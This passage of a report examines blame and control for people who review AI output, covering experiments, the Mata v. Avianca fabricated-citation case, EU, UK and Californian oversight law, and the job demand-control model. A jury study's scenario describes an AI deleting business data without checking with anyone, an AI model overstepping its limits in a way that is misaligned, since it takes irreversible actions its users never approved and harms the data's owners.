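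The paper compares doctors who accepted the AI's advice with doctors who rejected it. When the AI recommended the standard dose, all three groups of participants rated accepting the advice as more reasonable than rejecting it. When it recommended the unusual dose, the two choices were rated about equally reasonable. These results mix the effect of following the AI with the effect of following normal practice, because a doctor who rejects advice to give the standard dose goes against both. Grouping the average ratings by the dose the patient received separates the two effects.

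| Participants | Standard dose, following the AI | Standard dose, against the AI | Unusual dose, following the AI | Unusual dose, against the AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,202 US adults | 5.45 | 5.03 | 5.16 | 4.74 |
| 1,358 German adults | 5.24 | 4.94 | 4.80 | 4.73 |
| 248 German physicians | 6.03 | 5.79 | 6.07 | 5.31 |

Every group gave lower ratings to a doctor who had gone against the AI, whichever dose the patient got. The difference was statistically significant for both doses among US adults, only for the standard dose among German adults, and only for the unusual dose among German physicians. The differences were modest, and all the averages were above the midpoint of the scale, so participants leaned towards finding even the lowest-rated decision reasonable.

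The German physicians are the most useful group here because German courts rely heavily on medical experts they appoint. These physicians were volunteers from four university hospitals, not experienced court experts, but their answers suggest that professionals who judge a colleague may also hold disagreement with an AI against that colleague.

### Who should have checked the document?

Outside medicine, *Does anyone answer for AI errors in safety procedures?* (Tilo, 2026) describes a survey by TRADESAFE, an American supplier of workplace safety equipment. In September 2026 the company questioned 514 American workers in manufacturing, construction, warehousing, logistics and the skilled trades. It published the results on 6 October, according to *Survey Finds Errors in AI-Generated Safety Procedures* (Occupational Health & Safety, 2026).

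In a small experiment within the survey, each respondent read about a safety procedure that contained a mistake. Respondents were randomly assigned to read that a person had written the procedure, that an AI had drafted it and someone had reviewed it, or that an AI had drafted it without review. When the unreviewed draft led to a serious injury, 28 percent blamed the company's leaders, another 28 percent blamed the safety department, and only 9 percent blamed the employee who had handled the document.

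So the blame went up the hierarchy, the reverse of a moral crumple zone. But leaders and the safety department together got less blame when someone had reviewed the AI's draft, 39 percent compared with 56 percent. Tilo does not report whom respondents blamed instead. If they blamed the reviewer, the review protected the people in charge by shifting blame to that person. They may also have blamed the AI, or nobody, because they thought the company had done what it should. A reviewer might also belong to the safety department, in which case the combined figure would include some of the blame that reviewers received.

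Herbert Post, a vice president of TRADESAFE, concludes that every safety procedure needs a named person who signs it off and answers for it. That would make it clear whom to ask after an accident, but it would also make that person easy to blame for mistakes they had no time to find. Only 18 percent of survey respondents said their workplace had a formal policy on who is accountable for errors in AI-assisted safety documents. Seventy-four percent of company leaders said that someone independently reviewed the AI's drafts, compared with 23 percent of safety professionals. After an accident, the two groups could easily disagree about whether anyone had checked the draft and, if so, whose check had failed.

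### How overseers judge themselves

People who oversee a system may also blame themselves, whether or not outsiders blame them. In the drone experiment by Faas and colleagues, the AI left some participants with only one possible action. These participants felt less responsible for the final crash than those who had a choice, which is reasonable because the AI had in effect chosen for them.

In the first nine rounds, the AI always left the correct action available, so participants with only one option did better and decided faster than everyone else. To ensure that everyone experienced at least one crash, the researchers made every action fail in the tenth round, although some looked plausible. Participants then rated, on a seven-point scale, how much they agreed that they, the system and its developer had been responsible for the crash.

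Participants with a single option felt less responsible themselves, but ratings of the developer's responsibility did not differ between the groups. The paper is inconsistent about the AI itself. Its abstract reports no change in how participants judged the AI, while its results section reports a significant difference between the groups with one option and six.

In the last round, the participants who had a choice felt more responsible even though nobody could have saved the drone. They had no way of knowing that the other actions would have failed too. A reviewer who approves a harmful recommendation is often in the same position, since she rarely finds out what would have happened if she had refused. She may keep blaming herself for something she could not have prevented, even if no one else blames her.

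### Can the AI absorb the blame?

In Elish's metaphor, the human absorbs blame for the machine. Hohenstein and Jung (2020), in *AI as a moral crumple zone*, argue that the machine can also absorb blame for the human. They recruited 113 American students to chat by phone with a partner who was secretly working for the researchers. Each pair had ten minutes to agree on a ranking of nine people, with the top five getting places in a lifeboat. Some students used WhatsApp, and others used Google Allo, a messaging app in which an AI suggested replies. The partner followed a script and either cooperated or kept disagreeing until time ran out. Afterwards, each student divided responsibility for the outcome in percentages.

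When the pair failed to agree, students on WhatsApp gave their partner 84 percent of the responsibility on average, while students on Allo gave 64 percent. Both groups gave themselves similar shares, 17 percent on WhatsApp and 20 percent on Allo. Students on Allo gave the AI the remaining 16 percent or so, although a few who blamed it heavily pulled the average up. They also trusted their uncooperative partner more than students on WhatsApp did. When the pair agreed, students gave the AI almost no credit.

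The partner never used any of the suggested replies, so the AI had nothing to do with the partner's refusal to cooperate. Students blamed it anyway, much as people blame a human in a moral crumple zone. The questionnaire may explain part of the effect, because only the students on Allo had a third party to name. It cannot explain all of it, since students who had reached agreement could also name the AI and mostly didn't.

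This result fairly challenges the idea that blame always shifts from machines to people. It may not reassure reviewers, though, because the AI's involvement reduced the blame students placed on the other person in the conversation but didn't change how they saw their own part. The stakes were also trivial, whereas a patient who has been harmed wants compensation, which an AI cannot pay.

Nguyen and colleagues studied how people reassign blame when they can no longer place it on the AI. They had 199 Americans act as jurors, each judging two of four cases in which generative AI had contributed to an accidental harm. In one case, an AI system deleted important business data without checking with anyone. Participants first divided the fault among the victim, the person using the AI, the company that provided it and the AI itself. The researchers then told them that an AI is not a legal person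 and cannot be at fault, and asked them to divide the fault again.

In the first round, 69 of the 190 participants who passed the attention checks (36 percent) gave the AI some of the fault in at least one case. One of them gave it 65 percent of the fault for deleting the data and excused the company because it "wasn't directly involved in the deletion". Another blamed the AI but pointed out that it could delete files only if the company's settings allowed it. People who thought of everyday AI systems as having plans or feelings were hardly more likely to blame the AI, so believing that it has a mind does not seem to be the main reason people blame it.

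In 71 of the 97 judgements that had blamed the AI, at least some of its share went to the user, the victim or both after the AI dropped out, rather than all of it going to the company. Much of this comes from rescaling the remaining shares to total 100 percent. Suppose a participant had given 10 percent of the fault to the victim, 40 to the company, 35 to the user and 15 to the AI. Rescaling the first three gives roughly 12, 47 and 41, so the user and the victim both get more even though the participant has not changed her mind about them.

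One participant with those starting figures went much further, giving the victim 25 percent, the company 30 and the user 45. The company's share fell even though there was one fewer party to blame. In 26 of the 95 judgements where the comparison was possible, the company received less than its proportional share. These were a minority of judgements in a small study, and the users in these stories were giving the AI instructions, not reviewing its decisions. Still, the result shows that part of the blame people place on an AI may shift back to the humans nearby once a court requires someone to answer for the harm.

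### Lawyers who file invented citations

Sometimes the human deserves the blame. In 2023, two New York lawyers representing an injured airline passenger in *Mata v. Avianca* filed a document citing several court decisions that did not exist. Steven Schwartz had got the decisions from ChatGPT, and Peter LoDuca, whose role was something like a reviewer's, had signed the document without reading any of them. They did not withdraw the citations when the airline's lawyers said they could not find the cases. The judge fined the two men and their firm $5,000. He had no objection to lawyers using AI, but said they remained responsible for the accuracy of what they filed. Courts in several countries have since penalised other lawyers for similar filings.

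A lawyer in this position has a good deal of control. Checking whether a cited case exists takes a few minutes. Lawyers usually have days or weeks before a filing is due, and they can strike out any citation they can't confirm. LoDuca also got a second chance to check when the other side questioned the cases. The term "moral crumple zone" therefore doesn't fit him well, even though a machine made the original mistake.

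Elish's idea applies only to people who had little control. The filing in *Mata* could have produced a real moral crumple zone if a firm had told a junior employee to check two hundred citations in an afternoon, without access to a legal database, and then dismissed her for missing one. From the outside, the two cases would look much alike. The penalty in *Mata* also does not show how the judge would have divided blame between the lawyers and ChatGPT's maker, OpenAI, which was not a party to the case.

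### When the pattern appears

The pattern Elish described is clearest when a human and a machine both make a mistake, because people then blame the machine less than they would if it had acted alone. It does not appear when only the machine errs, or when a company releases an AI's work unchecked. Even when both err, it does not always appear, as the dilemma version of the car study shows. People also judge the human less harshly once they know about a careless developer or the system's error rate.

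The experiments provide much weaker evidence about control, the other half of Elish's definition. The standby drivers could have intervened and the radiologists had the scan in front of them, so participants were judging people who could have acted differently. Faas and colleagues varied how much choice people had, but asked them only about their own crash. A direct test would keep the wrong approval the same and vary how much time and information the reviewer had. One discouraging hint is that participants in the car study gave some blame even to the passenger of a fully self-driving car, who had no part in driving it.

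This matters most for reviewers who must approve every decision before it takes effect. Outsiders will see each harmful decision that gets through as a mistake by the machine followed by a mistake by the human, even if no reviewer could have spotted the problem.

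## Does the law give human reviewers the power to match their duty?

To approve a chatbot's recommendations properly, the nurse needs information, time and the power to refuse them. Several laws now push organisations to put a human in her position, and most of them call for more than the human's presence, generally authority and some competence. None of the main European, British and Californian rules mentions time.

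### The EU AI Act

The AI Act's heaviest duties apply to "high-risk" systems, such as those used in hiring, education, credit assessment and law enforcement. The Act divides these duties between the provider, which develops a system, and the deployer, which uses it. In the nurse's case, the provider is the chatbot's developer and the deployer is the hospital.

Article 14 mainly requires the provider to design the system so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. Under the European Commission's *Article 14*, which includes amendments up to July 2026, the people assigned to oversight must be able to understand the system's capacities and limits well enough to spot malfunctions, interpret its output correctly, disregard or reverse that output, and stop the system. They must also be able to stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on what a machine recommends.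 For systems that identify people remotely by their faces or other physical features, two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, although the law can waive this for police and border control.

Under Article 26(2), the hospital itself must assign oversight to people with "the necessary competence, training and authority, as well as the necessary support" (European Commission, *Article 26*).

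On paper, the two articles cover most of what a reviewer needs for control. A regulator could treat enough time as part of "necessary support", since a nurse with a minute per patient hardly seems to be getting the support she needs. But Article 26(3) leaves the deployer free to organise its own resources, and a hospital could cite this to defend its quotas. Gaube and colleagues are clearer about time, which they list among the organisational factors that determine whether oversight works.

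The division of duties causes another problem. *Automation bias in the AI Act*, a legal analysis, concludes that the Act, by focusing on providers, does not deal adequately with design and context as causes of the bias. The developer can warn the nurse that people tend to trust the chatbot too much, but the hospital sets her workload. The hospital may even use the warning against her later to show that she knew about the danger.

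Article 14 also suits some systems better than others. Baum and colleagues point out that the models of oversight behind it assume a human can step in at identifiable moments. An AI agent's work may have no such moments. They propose that whoever sets the agent to work should fix its limits in advance and specify when it has to stop and ask, which they think is arguably in line with Article 14. The person who sets those limits would have considerable control, but a junior colleague who only answered the agent's questions might have very little.

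Neither article applies to high-risk systems yet. The National Law Review reports that the Digital Omnibus, an amendment in force since 27 July 2026, postponed the duties for stand-alone systems such as hiring software from August 2026 to 2 December 2027. For AI in products already covered by EU safety law, such as medical devices, the date is 2 August 2028, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 26*. The later date would probably apply to the nurse's chatbot if it counted as a medical device. Until then, a hospital that gives her no real authority is not breaking either article.

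### When does human involvement count?

Article 22 of the GDPR, the EU's data protection law, gives people a right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. It makes exceptions for contracts, explicit consent and decisions that another law authorises. Article 22 does not require a human reviewer for every decision, but an organisation can avoid the restriction by adding one, which gives it a reason to add a person who only clicks to approve.

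Regulators have tried to close this loophole. In 2019 the ICO, the UK's data protection authority, summarised its own and European guidance, under which reviewers must not routinely apply the system's recommendation. Their involvement must be more than a token gesture, and they need the "authority and competence" to go against the system. If they lack these, the law treats the decision as fully automated.

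The EU's highest court went further in December 2023, in a case about SCHUFA, a German company that scores how likely people are to repay a loan. A lender had refused a woman a loan after receiving negative information from SCHUFA. When she asked SCHUFA how it had arrived at her score, it described its methods in general terms but refused to disclose how it weighted different factors, which it considered a trade secret. It also argued that it only supplied information and that lenders made the decisions.

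The CJEU rejected that argument. A poor score led banks to refuse a loan in almost all cases, so the score played a "determining role", and calculating it was itself an automated decision. The German court that referred the case had explained that otherwise SCHUFA would have no duty to explain the score because it had not made the decision, and the lender could not explain it because it did not have the information.

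A bank employee who rejects an application based on such a score is in much the same position as the nurse. The ruling moves the legal decision from the person nearest the customer back to the company that produced the score, which is roughly the reverse of a moral crumple zone. But the case was about two companies, and the court did not consider what the employee should answer for. A high rate of agreement with a system also does not prove that reviewers are rubber-stamping, because reviewers should accept most of a good system's recommendations.

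Article 22 remains in force but may still change. The European Commission proposed to amend it as part of a wider revision of digital law. In *The Digital Omnibus*, EDRi, a network of digital rights groups, welcomed an early draft from the member states that dropped the amendment. The member states agreed their negotiating position on 21 October 2026, according to the Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026). They will next negotiate with the European Parliament, White reports in *EU member states finalize Digital Omnibus negotiating stance*.

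### The UK and California

The UK rewrote its version of Article 22 in the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025. A decision now counts as solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in taking it. According to the law firm DAC Beachcroft, anyone applying this test has to consider how far the decision relied on automated profiling, and ministers can issue regulations on which kinds of involvement count. The new rules took effect on 5 February 2026, according to the law firm Pinsent Masons.

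The ICO consulted on draft guidance from 31 March to 29 May 2026 and expected to finish it that summer, according to Hogan Lovells. Under the draft, as summarised by the law firm Stevens & Bolton, a reviewer must have real authority, understand the basis of the output and be able to challenge or override it. The ICO's *Meaningful human involvement* describes how the same hiring process can pass the test for one applicant and fail it for another. For example, a manager may weigh up one candidate's score, profile and answers, then reject the next with a click because of a low automated score.

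The British reform also now lets organisations fully automate many significant decisions, provided that people can find out about the decision, contest it and get a human to intervene. This weakens the incentive to employ someone merely to make an automated decision look human. But it may move the problem to whoever handles the complaints, who will need the same information and authority as a reviewer.

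California's privacy regulator completed its rules on automated decisions in September 2025. They took effect on 1 January 2026, but businesses that already use such technology for significant decisions, such as hiring or lending, have until 1 January 2027 to comply with the main duties. Human involvement exempts a system from these rules only if the person knows how to interpret its output, analyses it along with other relevant information, and has the authority to change the decision. Otherwise, the business generally has to tell people about the system beforehand, explain its use on request and let them opt out.

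| Rule | Authority | Competence | Information | Time | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Articles 14 and 26 | Required | Required, with training | The system's limits and how to interpret its output | Not mentioned | Applies from December 2027 or August 2028 |
| GDPR, Article 22, as regulators read it | Required | Required | The relevant data about the case | Not mentioned | In force |
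| UK, Article 22A | Required by the draft guidance | Understanding of the output's basis | How far profiling drove the decision is part of the test | Not in the statute | In force since February 2026 |
| California | Required | Ability to interpret the output | The output and other relevant information | Not mentioned | In force, with a January 2027 deadline for existing users |

All four rules regulate organisations, so the reviewer benefits only if her employer gives her more control in order to comply. The GDPR, UK and Californian rules don't require this, because an organisation with a powerless reviewer can instead comply by treating its decisions as automated and providing the required safeguards.

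### Who has to pay, and whom can the employer punish?

A duty to provide oversight does not determine who compensates an injured patient or whether the hospital may discipline the nurse. Different bodies of law govern these questions, and the outcomes can differ.

Under the AI Act, the duty to provide oversight falls on the organisation. A hospital that assigned oversight to someone without authority could be fined up to 15 million euros or 3 percent of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. A nurse it employs would not be the deployer and could not be fined for this. A doctor who buys a high-risk system for her own practice might be both deployer and reviewer, and would then have to arrange the necessary support for her own reviewing.

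The AI Act does not settle who pays the patient. The European Commission proposed a separate directive on liability for AI in 2022 but withdrew it in 2025, so most claims depend on national law. Employers are usually liable for their employees' negligence at work, which protects the nurse's savings more than her reputation. To win, the patient often has to prove that an employee was careless, so the case may focus on the nurse's approval. A claim that the hospital itself ran an unsafe system would focus more on the quota.

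The patient might also sue the developer. The EU's new Product Liability Directive, which covers products placed on the market after 9 December 2026, treats software as a product. If a defective chatbot and a nurse's mistake together harm a patient, the nurse's mistake does not reduce what the developer owes the patient. National law may still let the developer recover some of the money from others who were at fault.

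An employer that has paid compensation can sometimes try to recover it from the employee, but German labour courts limit these claims. An employee normally owes nothing for slight negligence, a share for ordinary negligence and usually the full amount for gross negligence. The courts also consider how error-prone the work is and whether the employer could have insured against the loss. They therefore come close to considering how much control the worker had, although the rule predates AI by decades.

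Employment law governs discipline, and Articles 14 and 26 contain no rule on it. Most American employees work "at will", meaning their employer can dismiss them for almost any reason that isn't specifically illegal. In Britain, an employee who qualifies for protection against unfair dismissal can argue that the employer acted unreasonably, for instance by setting a workload that made checking impossible. A nurse may also have to answer to her professional regulator, whatever the hospital decides.

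In 2019, the ICO advised that reviewers should have the authority to override a system and be confident that they would not be penalised for doing so, according to Data Protection Report's *ICO blog post on AI and solely automated decision-making* (2019). This was advice on keeping human involvement meaningful, not an employment right. It also covers only overrides, so a nurse who was safe from punishment for overriding the chatbot could still lose her job for approving a bad recommendation.

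No court appears yet to have divided responsibility between an organisation that deployed an AI system and the employee it assigned to review the output. The jury in *Benavides v. Tesla* divided responsibility between a manufacturer and a customer. *Mata v. Avianca* was closer to the workplace situation because Peter LoDuca had signed his firm's filing without checking it. But the judge made LoDuca, another lawyer and the firm jointly responsible for a single penalty, without deciding each one's share of the fault. Under US federal rules, a law firm normally shares responsibility when its lawyers violate the requirements for filings.

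Courts may go on avoiding the question of how employer and reviewer should share responsibility. An injured person has little reason to sue a nurse when the hospital has more money and is liable for her mistakes anyway. Many claimants also settle, as Herzberg's family did with Uber. The reviewer's share is then more likely to be decided in a disciplinary meeting, where nobody has to publish reasons.

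### Can requiring oversight make things worse?

In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), Ben Green, a researcher on technology and public policy, examined 41 policies that call for people to oversee algorithms in government. He argues that the research gives little reason to expect people to do this job well. They often follow an algorithm's bad advice or override its good advice, and explanations and training do not reliably help.

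His second argument is that if oversight doesn't work, requiring it makes a flawed algorithm look acceptable without fixing anything. An agency can answer criticism of the algorithm by pointing out that a human makes the final decision. When something goes wrong, that person's role also makes it easier for the agency and the company that sold the algorithm to avoid blame, so on Green's account the requirement helps create the moral crumple zone.

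Green's evidence on performance comes from experiments and from real uses of algorithms, mostly in public services. His claim about blame rests on an argument about incentives, and he does not measure how often agencies punish the staff involved. He proposes that agencies justify using an algorithm at all, and provide evidence that the planned oversight works, before seeking approval from the public and its representatives. *The EU AI Act looks to implement human oversight*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, suggests this approach as an alternative for the AI Act.

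Rebecca Crootof, Margot Kaminski and Nicholson Price make a related criticism in *Humans in the Loop* (2023), a law review article. Lawmakers add a human to make up for a machine's weakness, as though the strengths of the two would simply add up, but the combination creates new problems, such as people losing concentration or relying on the machine. The article calls this the "MABA-MABA trap", after old lists of what "men are better at" and "machines are better at".

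They also show that the law puts humans in the loop for different purposes. A human may be there to correct errors, act as a backup in an emergency, give reasons for a decision, or make sure the person affected deals with another human. Sometimes the aim is to slow the process down, preserve jobs, or help people use the system. A human can also be there so that somebody is accountable.

These jobs need different resources. To correct errors, the nurse needs the patient's file and time to read it. To reassure a patient that a human is involved, she may need only to be present and willing to listen. To be accountable in the narrowest sense, she needs only to sign the decision. A rule that doesn't specify the job encourages an organisation to equip her for the least demanding one and later blame her for failing at the hardest. Article 14 is less vague. It states that oversight aims to prevent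 or minimise risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, which requires someone who can catch errors as well as sign the decision.

This also supports a reply to Green. Many policies he criticises ask only for a human to be present or have the final say, but Article 26(2) makes the deployer responsible for giving that person authority and support. If a regulator enforced it, a hospital could no longer defend itself just by naming the nurse. Her lack of authority would be evidence against the hospital, and she could cite the hospital's duty when she asked for a smaller workload or the power to take the chatbot out of use.

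The reply answers Green's argument about blame better than his argument about performance, since a nurse with full authority may still fail to notice a plausible error. It also depends heavily on enforcement, which looks difficult. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) finds no clear standard for when oversight is effective, or for when overseers understand a system's limits well enough. IAPP's *EU AI Act deployer evidence gaps SMEs will miss*, an article for privacy professionals, describes teams that treat an organisational chart as sufficient proof of compliance with Article 26(2), although a chart that names the person responsible for the chatbot's recommendations doesn't show whether that person has ever managed to stop one.

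Experience with data protection law also gives some reason for doubt. Guidance against token reviewers is years old, yet the ICO's *ADM impact assessment* (2026) still refers to evidence that organisations implement meaningful human involvement inconsistently. Inspectors could ask for more revealing evidence, such as how long reviewers spend on each case and what happened to those who disagreed with the system. The logs that Article 26(6) requires deployers to keep for at least six months might help show how long reviews take.

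### Britain's immunity for the person in the driver's seat

Britain takes liability away from the human in self-driving cars. Under the Automated Vehicles Act 2024, a person who could take control of an authorised car while it is driving itself is its "user-in-charge", and does not commit a driving offence if the car speeds or runs a red light. A company, the "authorised self-driving entity", answers to the regulator for how the car drives. Under a separate Act of 2018, a victim claims compensation from the car's insurer, which can then pursue the manufacturer.

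A car qualifies only if it can drive safely and legally without anyone watching the road. It may prompt the user to take over, but it has to allow enough time and remain safe if the user does not respond. Unlike the autopilot rules that Elish criticised, the British Act requires the regulator's approval for how the car hands over control.

The immunity ends when the time allowed for taking over runs out, after which the user is responsible as a driver. It covers only the driving itself, not matters such as insurance, the car's condition or where someone parks it. Drivers whose cars merely assist them get no protection, and neither would a safety driver testing unfinished software, as in Tempe. The government has planned to bring the full scheme into force in the second half of 2027, so the immunity is still untested in practice.

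The Act can excuse the user because it does not require the user to catch the car's mistakes. Catching mistakes is the reviewer's job, so a hospital could not offer the nurse the same immunity and still rely on her as its final check. To excuse her, it would have to stop requiring her approval and make someone else responsible for the recommendations. That would be safe only if the chatbot could work without her.

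## What does the job demand-control model predict about review work?

A nurse who remains the hospital's final check has to work through her queue every day, even if nothing ever goes wrong. The job demand-control model is a theory of how such work affects people. In *Job Demands, Job Decision Latitude, and Mental Strain* (1979), Robert Karasek proposed that people suffer most when they face heavy demands and have little say in how to meet them. He tested the idea on surveys of Swedish and American workers from the late 1960s and early 1970s. Most later evidence also comes from jobs without AI, such as nursing, teaching and factory work, so applying the model to people who review AI is an inference.

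### Demands and decision latitude

Job demands are the psychological pressures of getting the work done. Karasek's American data came from questions about whether people had to work fast, work hard and do a lot, whether they had enough time, and whether they faced conflicting demands. He left out physical demands such as heavy lifting.

Decision latitude is a worker's potential control over their tasks and conduct during the working day. It has two parts. Decision authority is the say a worker has, including freedom in how to do the job. Skill discretion is how much the job uses and develops the worker's abilities, for example by requiring creativity or new learning. According to the ILO Encyclopaedia's *Demand/Control Model* (2011), a reference article on occupational health, latitude covers only a person's own work, so a manager's power over others doesn't count.

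Karasek summed the two parts because they usually occur together. Their correlation in the American data was 0.48, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. He thought highly skilled work with little authority was rare, and his one example was the lumber grader, who inspects timber and sorts it by quality.

A review job is that exception because it combines high skill with little authority. AI may make this combination more common, because organisations often want a qualified person to check a system that the person has no power to change. Suppose a radiologist's job scores 9 out of 10 for skill and 1 for authority. Her average of 5 would look moderate, even though she can do little about a bad system.

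Karasek explained strain in terms of energy. Demands put a worker into an aroused state, and latitude lets the worker turn that energy into action. When the worker can't act, the energy stays inside and may show up as strain. On this account, a nurse who sees the chatbot make the same mistake every morning would suffer less if she could get it fixed. Small freedoms may help too. The ILO Encyclopaedia gives the examples of coffee breaks and fidgeting, which release tension during the day.

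A reviewer can make many decisions and still have little latitude. A reviewer may approve or reject 400 recommendations a day, but someone else has chosen the cases, the time allowed and the two options. One of the American survey questions was whether the job allowed a lot of decisions, and this reviewer could truthfully answer yes. The ILO Encyclopaedia acknowledges that the model fails for the most senior executives because decisions are the main demand of their work, which is also true of review work. Better questions for reviewers would be whether they can request more information, spend longer on a difficult case or stop the system.

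Cognitive psychologists predict, contrary to the demand-control model, that making many decisions is stressful in itself because it overloads people's capacity to process information. The ILO Encyclopaedia reports that most field studies support the model, although laboratory experiments can produce decision overload. A reviewer's job could cause strain in both ways, since it may combine many decisions with little freedom.

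### Four kinds of job

Combining high or low demands with high or low latitude gives four kinds of job. The examples in this table are American occupations, which the ILO Encyclopaedia classifies by their average characteristics.

| | Low latitude | High latitude |
|---|---|---|
| High demands | High-strain: assemblers, inspectors, waiters | Active: judges, doctors, nurses, managers |
| Low demands | Passive: billing clerks, janitors | Low-strain: repairmen, natural scientists |

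The model predicts that strain increases along one diagonal of the table, from low-strain to high-strain jobs, as demands rise and latitude falls. It predicts that learning increases along the other, from passive to active jobs, as demands and latitude rise together.

Learning needs both demands and control because a worker has to face a new problem and be free to try out a solution. If the solution works, the worker remembers it and can handle more next time. Passive jobs offer little to solve and little freedom to try anything, so skills fade. The ILO Encyclopaedia compares this to learned helplessness, in which people stop trying because their earlier efforts achieved nothing. Active jobs should cause only average strain, since their demands are heavy but people can do something about them.

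Inspectors, the occupation here closest to reviewers, fall in the high-strain group. Nurses as a whole fall in the active group, but a nurse who spends her shift approving a chatbot's recommendations, one a minute, has a job more like an inspector's. A hospital could therefore move her from active to high-strain work without changing her job title, and statistics about nurses in general would not show the change.

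### Four invented reviewers

Karasek stated the strain prediction as a "relative excess":

strain = job demands − decision latitude

The scores below, from 0 to 10, are invented to show what this formula implies for different kinds of review and monitoring work.

| Job | Demands | Latitude | Excess | Type |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claims reviewer on a quota | 9 | 2 | 7 | High-strain |
| Night-shift monitor of an automated system | 2 | 3 | −1 | Passive |
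| Investigator who may stop the system | 8 | 8 | 0 | Active |
| Auditor with few cases | 3 | 8 | −5 | Low-strain |

The claims reviewer has by far the highest predicted strain. The investigator works almost as hard, but she can take time over a case or stop the system, so her excess of demands over latitude is zero. Because a point of demands and a point of latitude measure different things, a score of zero doesn't mean she feels no strain, and the scores are only meaningful for comparing jobs.

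The monitor's excess is slightly lower than the investigator's, which makes the job look harmless. The formula cannot detect what is wrong with it, because subtracting latitude from demands gives much the same result when both are low as when both are high. Karasek used a second formula for job dissatisfaction, which he expected to depend on both diagonals. If *d* is how far a job's demands are above average, and *l* how far its latitude is above average, then

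dissatisfaction = (*d* − *l*)³ − (*d* + *l*)³

Here *d* − *l* represents strain and *d* + *l* represents how active the job is. Cubing them gives extreme jobs more weight and keeps the sign. If the average is 5 on both scales, the claims reviewer scores 342, the monitor 124, the auditor −126 and the investigator −216. The monitor is now the second most dissatisfied of the four, and the investigator is the least dissatisfied.

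So the model predicts strain for the claims reviewer but boredom and disengagement for the monitor. An employer who surveyed both only about exhaustion might conclude that only the claims reviewer had a problem. More latitude should help both, but cutting the monitor's workload would make an already passive job more passive.

A single score for demands also does not show how they change during a shift. The Tempe safety driver's job was passive on average, but it could become extremely demanding without warning. The model makes no specific prediction about such moments, so it probably suits reviewers with a steady queue better than operators who wait for an emergency.

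The claims reviewer may also reduce her own strain by approving files without reading them. The quota stays the same, but the effort of meeting it might fall from 9 to 3, reducing the excess from 7 to 1. Her dissatisfaction score would also fall, from 342 to 126, but would remain about as high as the monitor's. Karasek did not discuss this possibility. If this is right, rubber-stamping can be a way to cope with overload even when nobody fears blame, and it turns a high-strain job into something close to a passive one.

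### What the Swedish and American surveys found

The Swedish survey interviewed a random sample of about one adult in a thousand in 1968 and returned to the same people in 1974. The American survey dates from 1972, and Karasek's analysis of its questions about working conditions covers 950 employed men aged 20 to 65.

Demands and latitude were only weakly correlated, at 0.11 in the American data and 0.25 in the Swedish survey. In the American data, how demanding a man's job was explained about 1 percent of the variation in his latitude. Karasek wrote that the two should ideally go together, citing the maxim "Authority is commensurate with responsibility". The low correlations suggest that many employers did not follow it. Because the correlations were low, he could also separate the effects of demands and latitude, which would have been difficult if demanding jobs had always come with plenty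 of latitude.

He then compared the tenth of men in the most strained jobs with the tenth in the least strained. The percentages in this table are estimates from his statistical analysis.

| Symptom | Country | Most strained tenth | Least strained tenth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exhaustion | United States | 34% | 11% |
| Exhaustion | Sweden | 49% | 20% |
| Depression | United States | 43% | 17% |
| Depression | Sweden | 30% | 11% |

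"Exhaustion" meant problems such as trouble getting up in the morning and being completely worn out by evening. "Depression" meant a group of complaints that included nervousness and poor sleep, not a medical diagnosis. The two surveys asked somewhat different questions, so the gaps within each country are more informative than the differences between countries.

Exhausted people might describe their jobs more gloomily than others would, which could create a false link between job conditions and exhaustion. Karasek had some protection against this because Swedish officials had separately rated the skill that each occupation required, and their ratings gave similar results to the men's own answers. Men in high-strain jobs also took more sleeping pills and tranquillisers and had more sick days. But Karasek had no expert ratings of demands, so the demand half of the model relied on the men's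 own answers.

The repeated Swedish interviews helped answer another objection, that anxious people may simply end up in worse jobs. Among 1,926 men, those whose job strain rose between 1968 and 1974 tended to develop more symptoms. Those whose strain fell had fewer symptoms than before, although such complaints normally increase with age. A fixed personality trait cannot easily explain changes in the same person, but in some cases a change in health could have led to a change of job.

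Karasek studied only men because he thought housework complicated the link between women's jobs and their mental health. This is a serious gap, because women are several times as likely as men to have high-strain jobs, according to the ILO Encyclopaedia. Demanding jobs tend to come with somewhat more latitude for men but less for women.

Later research included women. *Relationship of job strain and iso-strain to health status* followed a group of American women and compared those in high-strain jobs with those in active jobs. Both kinds of job are demanding, so the comparison comes close to isolating the effect of latitude. The women in high-strain jobs had worse mental health and less vitality, and reported more pain.

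### Does it help to have colleagues?

Karasek acknowledged that his model left out relationships at work. In *Job Strain, Work Place Social Support, and Cardiovascular Disease*, Johnson and Hall (1988) added support from co-workers to the model, using a random sample of 13,779 Swedish men and women. Researchers call the combination of high demands, low control and low support "iso-strain" (short for isolated strain).

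People in jobs with high demands, low control and low support were 2.17 times as likely to have cardiovascular disease as people with low demands, high control and high support, after adjusting for age. The confidence interval was wide, from 1.32 to 3.56. The three conditions together had a stronger association with disease than the product of their separate effects. But the survey took place at a single point in time, so illness may have affected how people saw their work. It also measured cardiovascular disease rather than burnout.

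In the study of American women, low support also added to the risks of high-strain work for general health. A reviewer could get support from a colleague who gives a second opinion on a difficult case, or from a supervisor who defends a reasonable decision that turned out badly. A reviewer who works alone at home and is measured mainly by the number of cases closed may have neither.

The ILO Encyclopaedia warns that social relations can increase stress as well as reduce it, so more contact with other people does not always help. For example, a reviewer gets little support from a supervisor who watches their screen and complains about every delay.

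### Does low control lead to burnout?

Burnout consists of emotional exhaustion, cynicism towards the work and a reduced sense of accomplishment. In *A systematic review including meta-analysis of work environment and burnout symptoms* (2017), Aronsson, Theorell and colleagues looked only at studies that measured working conditions first and burnout at least a year later. They found 25 of good enough quality, many of them on specific groups such as nurses, dentists and teachers.

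Low control was associated with more emotional exhaustion later, with an odds ratio of 1.63. If 20 percent of people with good control become exhausted, a figure invented for illustration, their odds are 20 to 80, or 0.25. Multiplying by 1.63 gives odds of about 0.41 for people with low control, which corresponds to 29 percent. The odds ratio for high demands was 2.53, which would raise the same 20 percent to about 39 percent. Real rates vary a great deal between workplaces.

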